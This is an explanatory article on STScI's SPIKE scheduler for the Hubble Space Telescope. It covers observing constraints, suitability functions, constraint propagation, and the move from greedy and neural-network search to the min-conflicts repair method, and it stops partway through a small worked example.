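# SPIKE scheduling and human review of Hubble Space Telescope observation schedules

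## What has to be scheduled on Hubble, and who does it?

Planners use the SPIKE software (Science Planning Interactive Knowledge Environment) to work out, months ahead, roughly when the Hubble Space Telescope will make each observation. Hubble is a NASA observatory that has orbited the Earth since April 1990, and the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs its scientific operations. According to Johnston's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Astronomical Scheduling Problems*, STScI started the SPIKE project in 1987 and began using the system shortly after the launch.

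SPIKE is a constraint-based scheduler. Its users describe the conditions that a schedule has to meet, such as "not while the Sun is too close to the target" or "at least 90 days after the first exposure", and the software searches for a schedule that meets them. SPIKE produces only the long-range plan. A different program, run by a different group of people, turns each week of that plan into a timetable exact enough to command the spacecraft.

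### Why Hubble needs a schedule made in advance

Astronomers at ground-based telescopes traditionally got a block of nights and adjusted their observations for weather or instrument problems. Hubble's observers can make very few such changes, mostly because of the telescope's orbit. Glenn Miller and colleagues at STScI explained the reasons two years before launch in the *1988 Goddard Conference on Space Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Rash and Hughes, 1988).

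Hubble circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and the Earth hides a given target for up to 40 of them. The telescope must also stop observing while it crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the Earth's radiation belts come down to Hubble's altitude. A crossing can last 20 minutes. In the worst case, these interruptions leave 35 minutes of an orbit for observing. Some directions are off limits for part of the year because the telescope may not point close to the Sun (the planning papers of the time give 40 degrees as the limit). It must also point away from the Moon and the bright edge of the Earth. Power supply and temperature depend on how Hubble is oriented relative to the Sun, so on any date only some roll angles (the spacecraft's rotation about its line of sight) are allowed. This limits when an astronomer can align a spectrograph's slit with a galaxy.

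Hubble uses a pair of guide stars to stay steady, so an observation needs a date when a usable pair is available. A pair can still fail in use, for instance when one star turns out to be a double star that the telescope cannot track.

The telescope is also slow, taking about 15 minutes to turn 90 degrees. Switching instruments can take several hours, because there is not enough electrical power to keep them all ready. Robert Jackson and colleagues, in the same Rash and Hughes volume, worked out how this affects short exposures. A one-second spectrograph exposure in the middle of a run of similar exposures of the same target takes one second of telescope time, but a lone one-second picture with the wide-field camera could take 26 minutes: 10 to turn the telescope, 12 to find the guide stars and 4 to read out the data. Much of the value of a good schedule comes from putting the right observations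 next to each other, which is one reason STScI interleaves exposures from many programs instead of giving each program a block of time.

Hubble observations have to be planned weeks ahead because astronomers have little real-time control over the telescope. Hubble communicates with the ground through relay satellites that it shares with other users, and Jackson's group put real-time contact at about 20 percent of the time. *Spike*, Johnston's progress report after Hubble's first 18 months in orbit, describes what observers can do during that contact as essentially limited to small pointing corrections that bring a target into an instrument's aperture. Instructions for everything else must be loaded into the onboard computers beforehand. Jackson's group compared this to observing at a ground-based telescope and having to write a computer program for the whole night before it began.

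The schedule has to be made early, before it can be exact. Solar activity changes the density of the thin air at Hubble's altitude, and therefore the drag on the telescope, so STScI could accurately predict Hubble's position along its orbit only about three months ahead. It could predict the tilt of the orbit in space about a year ahead. A planner looking ten months ahead can therefore work out how many minutes per day a target will be visible while Hubble is outside the radiation region, but not at what time of day those minutes will fall. This is the physical reason for splitting the work into a coarse long-range plan and a detailed weekly one.

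### How much there is to schedule

Miller and Johnston, writing during Hubble's first year of operation in the early 1990s, described a yearly pool of about 300 observing programs. An observing program is the set of exposures, targets and conditions that an astronomer submits after winning time on Hubble. Together, the 300 programs contained tens of thousands of exposures on a few thousand targets. The 1988 papers give an estimate of about 30,000 exposures a year, while Johnston's report, written after Hubble had been in orbit for 18 months, gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 observations.

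Planners place exposures in groups called scheduling units (STScI now calls them visits), and Hubble executes each group without a break. A unit held about five exposures on average. This grouping reduces the number of items to place in a year to somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000.

Astronomers attach their own conditions to these units. One exposure may have to follow another, or come within a set number of days of it. A variable star may need repeat visits at fixed intervals, and a faint target may have to be observed while Hubble is in the Earth's shadow. Some exposures depend on the outcome of earlier ones or on an observation from the ground, and go ahead only when the astronomer tells STScI that the condition has been met. Conditions can link exposures that are months apart, so moving one unit in March may make another impossible in September.

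A committee of astronomers reviews the proposals, and STScI's director selects programs and gives each one a priority. In 1988 the plan was to have three classes. High and medium programs would both go ahead unless something technical prevented it, but planners could move a medium observation to make way for a high one. By the time Miller and Johnston wrote, the medium class had been dropped. High-priority programs made up about 70 percent of the estimated observing time, and STScI committed to carrying out all of them, barring unforeseen technical problems. Supplemental programs were used to fill the remaining time, and STScI deliberately accepted more of them than would fit. A supplemental program was scheduled largely because it happened to fit, so its proposer had only a moderate chance of receiving data.

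### From an accepted program to a command load

An astronomer with an accepted program described it in a structured text file, listing targets and exposures in astronomers' terms, such as the star, camera, filter and exposure time in seconds. Software checked the file for misspellings, missing entries and impossible settings. STScI had offered this form of submission since early 1986. In *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope*, a paper from the telescope's fourth year, Miller believed it was the first of its kind for a major scientific installation.

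The software that built the weekly schedule could not read such a file. It needed a far more detailed description, in a format that followed its own internal data structures. Jackson's group thought that asking astronomers to write in that format would burden them too much and lead to mistakes. An expert system called Transformation, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, did the translation and produced the scheduling units. It had to determine an acceptable order for the exposures, how to group them, where to insert extra observations, and which parameters to use in commanding the instruments (Gerb, *Transformation reborn*, 1991).

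The idea of automating this step dated from 1984. STScI first wrote Transformation in OPS5, a rule-based language, and later rewrote it in Lisp as a more conventional step-by-step planner. *Maintaining an expert system for the Hubble Space Telescope ground support* describes the OPS5 version as one of the very few rule-based systems that had reached day-to-day operation. It handled much of the routine work, so staff could spend their time on unusual programs. When somebody found a better way to carry out a type of observation, STScI could change the rules and process old programs again. Miller acknowledged that astronomers could not see the rules by which Transformation grouped their exposures, and that they often needed several rounds of correspondence with STScI to get the grouping they wanted. In 1994, STScI was working on the next version of the submission software, which was to give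 astronomers direct control over the grouping.

After Transformation, STScI used SPIKE in two ways. Staff first checked each program by itself to see when, or whether, its scheduling units could run. If they found a problem, they had the program changed, for instance by relaxing a condition. Planners then used SPIKE on the whole pool to commit each unit to a particular week in a plan that could span several years. Both uses relied on a suitability function, SPIKE's numerical rating of each possible start time. In later years, STScI gave most units a range of weeks, called a plan window, instead of a single week.

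In practice, according to Johnston, STScI produced a true long-term schedule with SPIKE only once in the first 18 months. Many astronomers had to revise their programs after the discovery that Hubble's main mirror had the wrong shape. There were too few finished programs to fill a year, and planners mostly used SPIKE to pick observations for about two months ahead.

The list of units for a given week then went to the Science Planning and Scheduling System (SPSS), which schedules at the scale of minutes. SPSS puts the week's observations in order, fits them around the actual times of occultations and radiation crossings, and generates the detailed sequence of commands. *Investigations into Generalization of Constraint-Based Scheduling Theories* (Muscettola and Smith, 1996) describes a sizable group of "operations astronomers" who interactively guided the placing of observations on the timeline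 and had to check the result by hand against physical constraints that SPSS did not model properly. Muscettola and Smith were at Carnegie Mellon University, developing their own scheduler for the same weekly problem, so they had reason to emphasize the labor SPSS required, but theirs is one of the few descriptions of this work from outside STScI.

SPSS also reported back to SPIKE which units it had placed in the week's schedule, with their start times and roll angles, and planners had to find new weeks for the rest. After Hubble made the observations, the data-processing system supplied a definitive list of what had happened, and SPIKE flagged any differences from the schedule for its user.

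Schedules went last to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which houses Hubble's control center. STScI's page *How Is HST Scheduled?* describes the current timetable. Each weekly schedule starts on a Monday at 00:00 Universal Time. Work on it begins three weeks earlier, and about five days before the start, STScI sends the command loads to Goddard for final checking and verification.

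According to the same page, a program coordinator enters the astronomer's program into STScI's database and prepares its observations for scheduling. The Long Range Planning group works with the whole pool of observations and assigns the windows, which today run from half a day to eight weeks. The Short Term Scheduling group builds each week's schedule. Papers from the early 1990s use looser terms, mostly "planners" and "STScI staff", so readers can't always tell which of these jobs a person was doing. But long-range planners and weekly schedulers have been separate for as long as SPIKE and SPSS have.

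### Why STScI began SPIKE

NASA originally expected SPSS alone to turn a year's accepted observing programs into spacecraft instructions. SPSS was the central part of a larger package, the Science Operations Ground System (SOGS), which the aerospace contractor TRW built under a 1981 contract.

SOGS had a poor reputation by the late 1980s. M. Mitchell Waldrop reported on it in *Science* in March 1989, and Scott (1989), in the newsgroup post *Space Telescope Software*, shared long excerpts selected by the programmer Paul Eggert. Waldrop found dozens of programmers at STScI still repairing a system that had supposedly been finished three years earlier and ran at a third of its optimum speed. Its cost had risen from $30 million to about $70 million. The code had reached about a million lines, roughly ten times the estimate, and fixing one part tended to break another. Waldrop judged that the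 software would have crippled Hubble if the telescope had launched in October 1986, as planned before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Waldrop traced the trouble to the specification. NASA had asked for a scheduler that worked minute by minute, on the unspoken assumption that a schedule for a month or a year would be the sum of thousands of these short schedules. But ten observations can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion. A scheduler has to rule out most of these orders at a coarser level before it works out the minutes, and SOGS had no way to do this.

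Miller's team, writing as insiders, had described similar problems a year earlier in the Rash and Hughes volume. They said SPSS could produce good detailed schedules a few days long, but over longer periods it tried only a few possible times for each exposure and so missed better ones. It computed exact orbital events even for dates when nobody could predict them. It also lacked many constraints, which were hard to add, and when related exposures fell into different weeks, someone had to coordinate them by hand. Muscettola and Smith put the practical limit of SPSS at one or two weeks.

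STScI was already working on a response when Waldrop's article appeared. In *Expert systems tools for Hubble Space Telescope observation scheduling*, Miller, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987) proposed a set of tools to work alongside the existing ground system, including graphic displays for judging a plan and a way to analyze the whole pool of observations over the long range. They had a first prototype running on a Lisp workstation. They proposed to supplement SPSS rather than replace it, and STScI followed that approach. It kept SPSS for the weekly schedule, with extensive modifications, and used SPIKE for long-range scheduling.

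## How does SPIKE represent constraints and preferences?

SPIKE represents every constraint and preference as a function of time, which its developers called a suitability function. Miller and Johnston defined a constraint as any factor that describes when it is possible or desirable to plan an activity. Such factors include the position of the Sun and an astronomer's wish for a second exposure months after the first.

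### One number for each start time

A suitability function assigns a number to each possible start time for an observation. A value of 0 means the observation cannot start then, while 1 is nominal, meaning an ordinary good time. Values in between mark times that are allowed but less desirable.

*Scheduling with neural networks* describes the functions as running over continuous time, but a computer can store them as step functions. *Ground Based Astronomy Scheduling Problem Specification* (Hawkins, 2007) sets out the format for a competition that used SPIKE to simulate a ground-based telescope. In that format, each function is a list of times and values, and each value holds until the next time on the list.

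For a single observing program, planners can examine the exposures inside each scheduling unit. When they plan the whole pool, SPIKE drops the exposure details and treats each unit as one item.

### Kinds of constraint

No schedule may break a strict constraint. Miller and Johnston's example is the rule against pointing Hubble too close to the Sun, which SPIKE represents with zeros on the forbidden dates. A preference makes some times worse than others without ruling them out. For example, they say that a spacecraft roll deviation of up to 30 degrees is sometimes allowable, but planners should avoid it unless necessary. SPIKE represents this preference with values between 0 and 1. Both use the same type of function, so one constraint can express a preference over part of the year and a prohibition over the rest.

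Constraints also differ in whether they depend on the rest of the schedule. Absolute constraints, such as Sun avoidance, guide star availability, and the eclipse times of two stars that orbit each other, depend only on time. SPIKE can calculate these functions before scheduling begins. Relative constraints connect two or more observations. If observation B must come at least 90 days after observation A, SPIKE can't determine exactly which dates are open to B until A has a date.

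*Automated Observation Scheduling for the VLT* (Johnston, 1988) adds resource constraints, which link scientifically unrelated observations that draw on the same limited supply, such as exposure time, data storage or relay satellite time. SPIKE represents each resource as a suitability function too, and its value for a week falls as observations committed to that week use up the resource (Sponsler and Johnston, *An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity*).

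Because every constraint takes the same form, programmers can add a new one without rebuilding the scheduler. Johnston tested this on a very different problem, scheduling 50 programs over 183 nights on the European Southern Observatory's 3.6-meter telescope in Chile. Astronomers had named first- and second-choice months and asked for dark, gray or bright moonlight. Switching between optical and infrared instruments took a night of setup. Johnston's team had to define three new constraints and one new type of activity, but did not have to change any of SPIKE's existing scheduling software. The experiment was still under way when he described it, so it is better evidence that the representation is flexible than that the schedules were good.

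### Why SPIKE multiplies the values

Most observations have several constraints, and SPIKE needs a single rating for each start time. It gets one by multiplying. If an observation has n constraints with suitability functions s₁ to sₙ, its overall suitability at time t is

S(t) = s₁(t) × s₂(t) × … × sₙ(t)

If any value is 0, the product is 0, however high the other values are. If the values were averaged instead, a date with perfect guide stars (1) but a target too close to the Sun (0) would score 0.5, and a forbidden date would look mediocre.

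Preferences accumulate under the same rule. Three mild objections of 0.8 multiply to 0.512, almost the same as a single objection of 0.5.

Johnston gave two reasons for using multiplication. It matches an intuitive idea of how to combine evidence for and against a given time, and he argued that it follows logically from two plausible assumptions, that the combination should be associative and monotonic. Associative means that the grouping of the constraints doesn't affect the result, so SPIKE can combine Sun and roll first and add guide stars later. Monotonic means that improving one factor never makes the total worse.

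The second assumption has to be slightly stronger, because taking the lowest value also satisfies both conditions as stated. It must require that improving any factor raises the total, as long as no factor is 0. If SPIKE used the lowest value, a date with one objection of 0.5 would rate the same as a date with three such objections, whereas multiplication rates them 0.5 and 0.125.

Hawkins gives a worked example for the star Betelgeuse seen from Mauna Kea in Hawaii. One function rates the star's height in the sky, because light from a low star passes through more air. The other is 1 when the Sun is far enough below the horizon and 0 when it is not. At the start, the star is about 63 degrees from the point overhead, so its rating is 0.25. Since it is night, the product of the two functions is also 0.25. After about 2 hours and 20 minutes, the star is high enough for a rating of 1. About 39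 minutes later, the Sun crosses the twilight limit and the product drops to 0, although the star's own rating is still 1.

### An invented example

In this invented example, which is much smaller than any real Hubble plan, observations A and B have to fit into an eight-week period. In weeks 1 and 2, A's target is too close to the Sun. In weeks 3 and 4, A is possible only at an awkward roll angle, which STScI has rated 0.5. B's only restriction is that it must follow A by two to three weeks.

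| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Sun avoidance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: roll preference | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: product | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: after applying the link to B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: before A has a date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: with A fixed in week 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

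On its own, A could run in any week from 3 to 8. The link rules out weeks 7 and 8, because B would then fall in week 9 or later, after the period ends. The link also means that B cannot run before week 5, because A cannot run before week 3. This leaves weeks 3 to 6 for A and weeks 5 to 8 for B, before anyone has made a scheduling decision.

Suppose a planner now fixes A in week 5, one of its two best weeks. B must follow two or three weeks later, so it can only run in week 7 or 8. If the planner had chosen week 3 for A, B could have run in week 5 or 6.

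A strict limit on B can also force A into a poor week. If B's guide stars were available only in week 5, A would have to run in week 3, when its suitability is 0.5.

### How a decision spreads through linked observations

When a planner or the search software commits a unit to a week, SPIKE recalculates the suitability functions of the units linked to it. SPIKE's developers call this propagation. Each commitment generally leaves fewer possible times for those linked units.

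Sponsler and Johnston use the term "dependency cluster" for a set of activities connected, directly or indirectly, by such links. A cluster often corresponds to one scientific experiment, such as a series of visits to a variable star. A change to one activity can affect all the others in its cluster, including those the astronomer never mentioned together with it.

SPIKE prepares for this by working out the indirect links in advance. Suppose we add a third observation, C, to the invented example, and C must follow B by one to two weeks. The two specified gaps imply that C must follow A by at least 2 + 1 = 3 weeks and at most 3 + 2 = 5 weeks. SPIKE stores this as a separate constraint.

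In the eight-week example, the derived link immediately rules out week 6 for A, because C would then fall in week 9 at the earliest. If the planner fixes A in week 5, SPIKE can restrict C to week 8 without working through B. B can no longer run in week 8, as it could before C was added, and has to run in week 7.

This calculation happens before the schedule search starts. According to Johnston's report on the first 18 months in orbit, the Transformation expert system uses SPIKE's machinery to collect the time links and make them "path-consistent". This means that for any three linked units, the allowed gap between the first and the last is never looser than the two intermediate gaps imply. Transformation saves the results in files with the units.

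The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of linked units. A group of 20 has 190 pairs, each of which may need a stored constraint. But Miller and Johnston found the gain in scheduling speed well worth the extra computation and memory.

Propagation continues after observations begin. *Achieving Stable Observing Schedules in an Unstable World* (Giuliano 1998) describes a later version of the process in which SPIKE runs every night. After Hubble has made the first of a set of linked observations, the software adjusts the plan windows of the rest to fit the actual time of the first.

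### Where the numbers come from

Miller and Johnston list the ability to express "human value judgments" among SPIKE's important features, along with its handling of constraints that can never be violated. Miller repeated the phrase three years later. Johnston had written more generally in 1988 that scheduling criteria "basically represent human decision rules and value judgements".

In practice, people set the preference values. Software can calculate that a certain date would require a roll of 20 degrees from the nominal angle, but a person has to decide whether that roll should get a 0.9 or a 0.3. The choice depends on how much weight STScI gives the extra strain on power and temperature compared with other drawbacks, such as stray light or a shorter view of the target in each orbit. Once someone has turned "should be avoided unless necessary" into a number, SPIKE applies that number to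 every unit the rule covers. Some human judgment is therefore part of the plan before there is a schedule for planners to review.

The tables in Hawkins's specification show how a user enters such a judgment. They are for a ground-based telescope, so Hubble's values would have been different. In the default table, a target has a value of 1 within 31 degrees of the point overhead, 0.8 up to 46 degrees, 0.5 up to 61, 0.25 up to 71, 0.1 up to 76, and 0 beyond that. Hawkins's table for Betelgeuse keeps the 0.1 up to 89 degrees, so a target at 80 degrees is poor but allowed under that table and forbidden under the default. Users can also give a single observation its own table in place of the default.

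A preference could also become a prohibition during scheduling. In one of SPIKE's automated search methods, users could set a tolerance, and the software treated any suitability below it as 0.

Shortly before launch, Sponsler and Johnston proposed a number for ranking which units to reschedule first when they had lost their place in the schedule. Like a suitability, it is a product of several ratings. One is the share of a linked group that is already scheduled, so a group with three of its four units placed gets 0.75. They called this measure subjective because it rests on the view that finishing an experiment matters more than starting one. Another rating is 1 for a high-priority program and 0 for a supplemental one, which gives supplemental units that have not yet been scheduled a chance at the free time.

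Another rating falls each time SPSS rejects a unit. It is 1/2 after two rejections and 0 after three. Because the ratings are multiplied, a third rejection leaves the unit with no rescheduling priority, however high its other ratings are. SPIKE's developers chose the limit of three themselves. They had built prototypes and done only preliminary tests, so their paper is better evidence of how they thought about encoding preferences than of what STScI did in daily operations.

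Astronomers also supply some of the judgments. Johnston pointed out that a scheduler can only use preferences that the astronomer has stated or that follow from something else in the proposal. He expected that future proposals might need significantly more detail for this reason. If an astronomer strongly prefers March but leaves that out, SPIKE will rate March and April equally if other conditions are the same.

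A suitability function compares possible times for one observation. It does not rate the observation's scientific value against that of others; SPIKE stored that judgment separately, as the program's priority. Johnston considered balancing competing aims, such as choosing between a high-priority observation and one better suited to current conditions, to be one of the core problems for any scheduler. SPIKE could use suitability functions to calculate the consequences of such a choice, but people still had to decide how much each aim should count.

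### What a weekly plan leaves out

In SPIKE's original Hubble plans, a unit committed to a week could start at any time in that week. According to Sponsler and Johnston, the commitment assured the operators of SPSS, the weekly scheduling system, that the unit would fit somewhere in the week, and the operators had to find a start time.

This can hide problems with linked observations. In the invented example, putting A in week 5 and B in week 7 appears to meet the required two-week gap. But if A runs on the Sunday at the end of week 5 and B on the Monday at the start of week 7, they are only eight days apart. A person or other software therefore also has to check the actual dates.

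Several of SPIKE's search methods used a unit's average suitability over the week, which can also hide the difference between a mediocre week and a partly forbidden one. A unit that may not start during the first half of a week but has nominal conditions in the second half would average 0.5, and so would a unit with an awkward roll angle all week. The weekly scheduler has only half the week for the first unit, but can place the second on any day with some loss of quality.

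The long-range plan accounts for some conditions only statistically. Since Hubble's exact position is unknown so far ahead, SPIKE estimates how much time will be lost to the radiation region and the limited availability of relay satellites, but it can't predict when the interruptions will come. The estimate for a week may be about right even if a particular observation turns out not to fit between them. Similarly, two units can fit within the weekly totals for exposure time and data volume but still need the same few hours. The plan also doesn't order the units within a week, so it can't include the exact time the telescope will need to turn from each target to the next.

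STScI chose this coarse resolution for Hubble, but the suitability functions don't require it. Miller and Johnston considered weeks a convenient division of time that made the problem much smaller without artificially limiting the schedule. Johnston reports that developers also used SPIKE to schedule two X-ray satellites minute by minute, ASTRO-D and XTE, which were then still in preparation. The rules for combining and propagating constraints carried over directly, but the developers had to add precise models of events such as the Earth blocking a target, and a new type of task that could stop during an interruption and resume afterwards.

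## How does SPIKE search for a schedule?

Suitability functions rate the possible weeks for each scheduling unit, and SPIKE must then choose among them for the whole pool at once. SPIKE's developers first wrote a scheduler that placed one unit at a time and never moved it again. They then built a neural network. By late 1991 they had replaced it with a simpler program that starts from a complete but flawed schedule and repairs it. Miller and Johnston also mention prototypes of a rule-based expert system and of a genetic algorithm that selected from a population of the network's schedules, but STScI used both prototypes less.

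### Measuring the quality of a schedule

To compare schedulers, the developers needed a measure of how good a schedule is. One that SPIKE could easily calculate was summed suitability. For each unit, the software takes the highest suitability in any week still open to it, then adds these values together:

summed suitability = Σᵢ maxₜ sᵢ(t)

Here sᵢ(t) is the suitability of unit i in week t. Once a unit has a week, only that week counts.

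In this invented example, three units compete for three weeks, and each week has room for one unit.

| Unit | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Before any units are committed, the summed suitability is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, an upper limit that no real schedule can reach in this example. Y has to take week 1, which pushes X to week 2 and Z to week 3, for a total of 2.6. Miller and Johnston say schedules often fall short of the limit because giving one unit its best week can force another into a worse one.

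The sum is the same for two units at a suitability of 1 as for four units at 0.5, although the second schedule contains twice as many observations. SPIKE's developers therefore also counted the units that became impossible to schedule. Johnston lists the number of observations and the total observing time as further measures. He gives no formula for combining the measures, so the best schedule depends partly on which one a person cares about most.

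### Placing one unit at a time

The earliest scheduler used a greedy algorithm, which chooses what is best for one unit without considering the others. It picks one unit and one week by some rule, commits the unit to that week, and propagates the effects to the other units. It repeats this until it can't place any more units.

SPIKE offered several rules for picking the next unit. One picked the unit with the highest average suitability in any week or, in a tie, the first of the tied units examined. Another picked the unit with the least time available. A third started with the units that had the most links to other units and broke ties by picking the one with the least time available.

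The highest-suitability rule can fail even on the three-unit example. X, Y and Z all have a best value of 1. If the program examines X first, it may put X in week 1, and Y then can't be scheduled. Z goes in week 2, week 3 stays empty, and the summed suitability is 2. The rule that starts with the least available time would have placed Y first and avoided this mistake. But it also assigns each unit permanently before the program has worked out where the rest will go.

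These strategies were fast. Their well-known drawback, according to Miller and Johnston, was that they could produce very poor schedules that left out many units and placed others at times of low suitability. Users could reduce this problem by defining a "focus set", which restricted a strategy to some of the units. For example, a planner could have the program place all the high-priority units before any supplemental ones. During Hubble's first observing cycle, planners placed most units by hand and used the greedy strategies to help.

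### The neural network

Johnston and Hans-Martin Adorf, of the European Southern Observatory's Hubble group near Munich, developed the second scheduler, which uses an artificial neural network. Such a network consists of many simple elements, called neurons, that add up their inputs and switch on or off depending on the total. In SPIKE's network, the neurons form a grid with one row for each scheduling unit and one column for each week. If the neuron in row A and column 5 is on, unit A is scheduled for week 5. A plan for 1,000 units over 52 weeks needs 52,000 neurons.

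SPIKE calculated its neural network's connection strengths from the suitability functions, so the network didn't have to learn them from examples, as many neural networks do. Suitabilities are multiplied together but a neuron's inputs are added, so the program used logarithms, which turn products into sums. A nominal suitability of 1 becomes an input of 0, and a suitability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69. A suitability of 0, which marks a forbidden time, has no finite logarithm, so the program used a negative number too large for any positive inputs to outweigh.

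Connections between rows represented the links between units. If unit A's neuron for week 5 was on, it sent each of unit B's neurons the logarithm of B's suitability given that choice. When a week had too little time or data storage left for a unit, the unit's neuron for that week received a large negative input.

The program picked a row at random. It found the neuron in that row whose state was most inconsistent with its input, such as one that was on despite a strongly negative total input, and switched it. It repeated this until every neuron's state was consistent with its input.

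The basic design, a Hopfield network, always settles into a stable state. Its connections are symmetric, meaning any two neurons affect each other equally, and each switch lowers a quantity called the network's energy. Many stable states are useless as schedules. The network can stop with some units unassigned because every remaining week conflicts with something. According to Miller and Johnston, even a schedule with no observations counted as a solution in SPIKE.

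Johnston and Adorf solved this with "guard" neurons, which they describe in *Learning in Stochastic Neural Networks for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Each row has one guard, which switches on when the row is empty. It then adds a positive input large enough to outweigh any negative input to the other neurons in the row, so one of them can switch on even if it causes a conflict. That conflict may switch off a neuron in another row, whose guard then switches on. The network can therefore undo earlier choices, which the greedy strategies couldn't.

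The guards affect the main neurons by a different rule from the one by which the main neurons affect them, so the network is no longer symmetric and may never settle. It can cycle through the same few states indefinitely. The program therefore stopped after a set number of switches, and a user could then start it again. *Scheduling with neural networks* calls this a Las Vegas-type algorithm, meaning that it makes random choices and may fail on a given run, but any solution it returns is valid. It therefore makes sense to run it many times.

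Johnston and Adorf tested the network on the N-queens problem, the puzzle of placing N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. The network solved it for 1,024 queens in less than 12 minutes. It used 1,196 switches, and any method that starts from an empty board needs at least 1,024.

The researchers also tried letting the network record extra constraints implied by the original ones. On a harder logic puzzle with 25 unknowns, the network without this addition found a solution within a set limit in only about 10 percent of runs. With the addition, its success rate rose sharply after a few training runs. SPIKE's stored indirect links between units help its search in a similar way.

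### Why the network worked

A group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California wanted to know why the network did so much better than conventional search programs. They and Johnston published their answer in *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992).

The usual method for such problems was backtracking, which places one item after another without allowing any conflict. When no conflict-free placement is left for an item, the program goes back and tries a different choice. The group first suspected that the network did better because it searched at random instead of in order. If good solutions are clustered together, an ordered search that starts in the wrong place can take a long time to reach them.

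They tested this with a program that built a full arrangement from random choices and started over whenever the result was wrong. On N-queens, it beat simple backtracking but did far worse than the network, so randomness could not be the whole explanation.

Their second idea was that the network had more information than a backtracking program, which has information only about the items it has already placed. The network had a nearly complete schedule, faults included, and could take into account how each possible change would affect everything else. Minton and colleagues concluded that the network succeeded because each switch tended to reduce the number of conflicts. They expressed this as the min-conflicts heuristic, which doesn't need a neural network. It picks an item that is in conflict and gives it the value that leaves the fewest conflicts.

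A short program using this rule did even better than the network on N-queens. It needed about 50 repairs whether the board had a hundred queens or a million, and it solved the million-queen problem in less than four minutes on a workstation of the time. Much of this success came from the starting position. The program first placed each queen where it conflicted with the fewest queens already on the board, which left an average of about 13 queens in conflict out of a million. When the program started from a random position instead, the number of repairs grew in proportion to the size of the board.

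For Hubble, the group compared the two methods on representative data that STScI used to test SPIKE. The min-conflicts program was as effective as the network, used much less memory and ran about ten times faster. Some of the speedup came from the programming language, since the min-conflicts program was in C and the network was in Lisp. STScI replaced the network in SPIKE with the min-conflicts method.

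Minton and colleagues also worked out when the rule is likely to choose badly. They considered a simplified problem with exactly one solution, in which each item has k possible values and c constraints linking it to other items. They called a choice a mistake if the program would have to change it later. Let d be the number of items that still have the wrong value, and p the probability that a wrong value conflicts with any one linked item. As long as d is less than pc,

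P(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

The idea behind the formula is that the right value can conflict only with items that have wrong values, so it has at most d conflicts. A wrong value can conflict with any linked item and has pc conflicts on average. When d is small, the right value usually has the fewest conflicts.

Suppose each unit has 10 possible weeks and 40 links, and a wrong week has an even chance of conflicting with each linked unit. If 12 units are still in the wrong week, the formula allows for a mistake in up to 37 percent of choices. If only 4 units are in the wrong week, the limit falls to about 1 in 40,000. Hubble has many acceptable schedules and far less regular constraints, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they show why a good starting schedule helps so much.

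The rule works poorly when a few constraints matter far more than the rest. Minton and colleagues give the example of a student's four-year course plan that is almost perfect, except that the college doesn't offer one first-year course that year. If later courses depend on it, the student may have to rearrange the whole plan, but the number of conflicts barely reflects this. They thought Hubble's problem mostly avoided such cases, partly because SPIKE stores indirect links as well as direct ones, so a badly placed unit breaks several stored constraints instead of one and has a higher conflict count.

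The group also found a standard problem on which min-conflicts did worse than simple backtracking, an older method. The task was to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points had the same color. When the points had few connections, min-conflicts often produced two regions that were each colored correctly but conflicted where they met. It then moved the boundary back and forth without making progress.

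The min-conflicts rule was less successful on another NASA scheduling problem, preparing the Space Shuttle on the ground. In *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair*, Zweben, Davis and colleagues (1992) also started with a flawed schedule and repaired it. They found that some knowledge of the constraints made the repairs much faster. But the min-conflicts rule has to check the consequences of every possible move, and in their system this extra calculation made performance worse. The case for using the rule in SPIKE therefore rests on the tests with Hubble data.

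### The method STScI adopted

Johnston's report after 18 months in orbit describes the program that replaced the network. (STScI later used a stochastic search to assign plan windows.) A conflict in this program can be a broken time link or a week with more observations than it has room for. The program works as follows:

1. It makes a starting schedule that includes every unit, even if some conflict. It places the most constrained unit first, meaning the one with the fewest weeks that tie for the lowest number of conflicts. The unit goes into one of those weeks, and suitability breaks any tie.
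2. It picks the unit with the most conflicts in its current week. The developers call this max-conflicts selection.
3. It moves that unit to the week in which it would have the fewest conflicts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up a preset amount of effort.
5. It removes units that still conflict until the remaining schedule is valid. It chooses them by low priority, a high number of conflicts and low suitability in their assigned week.
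6. If the removals have left gaps, it goes through the unscheduled units once and fills the gaps with the best ones that fit.

Miller and Johnston describe an earlier version that placed the units in random order in step 1. Johnston's team also tried backtracking during the repairs, but hill climbing gave better results for the computing time. In hill climbing, the program makes the best available move and keeps no record of alternatives to return to.

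Because the method is fast, STScI typically ran it many times and kept the best schedule as its baseline. A user could stop a run at any time after step 1 and still get a valid schedule, since the program only had to remove the units in conflict. A longer run gave the program more chances to keep those units in the schedule.

### A small schedule, repaired

The three units from the earlier example show how the repairs work. Suppose the program starts with X and Y in week 1 and Z in week 2.

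| Step | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X, Y | Z | empty | X with Y |
| Move X to week 2 | Y | X, Z | empty | X with Z |
| Move Z to week 3 | Y | X | Z | none |

X and Y have one conflict each, so the program can pick either. If it picks Y, nothing changes, because Y can only run in week 1. If it picks X, it finds one conflict in week 1 (with Y) and one in week 2 (with Z). X's suitability is 1 in both weeks, so the program chooses a week arbitrarily.

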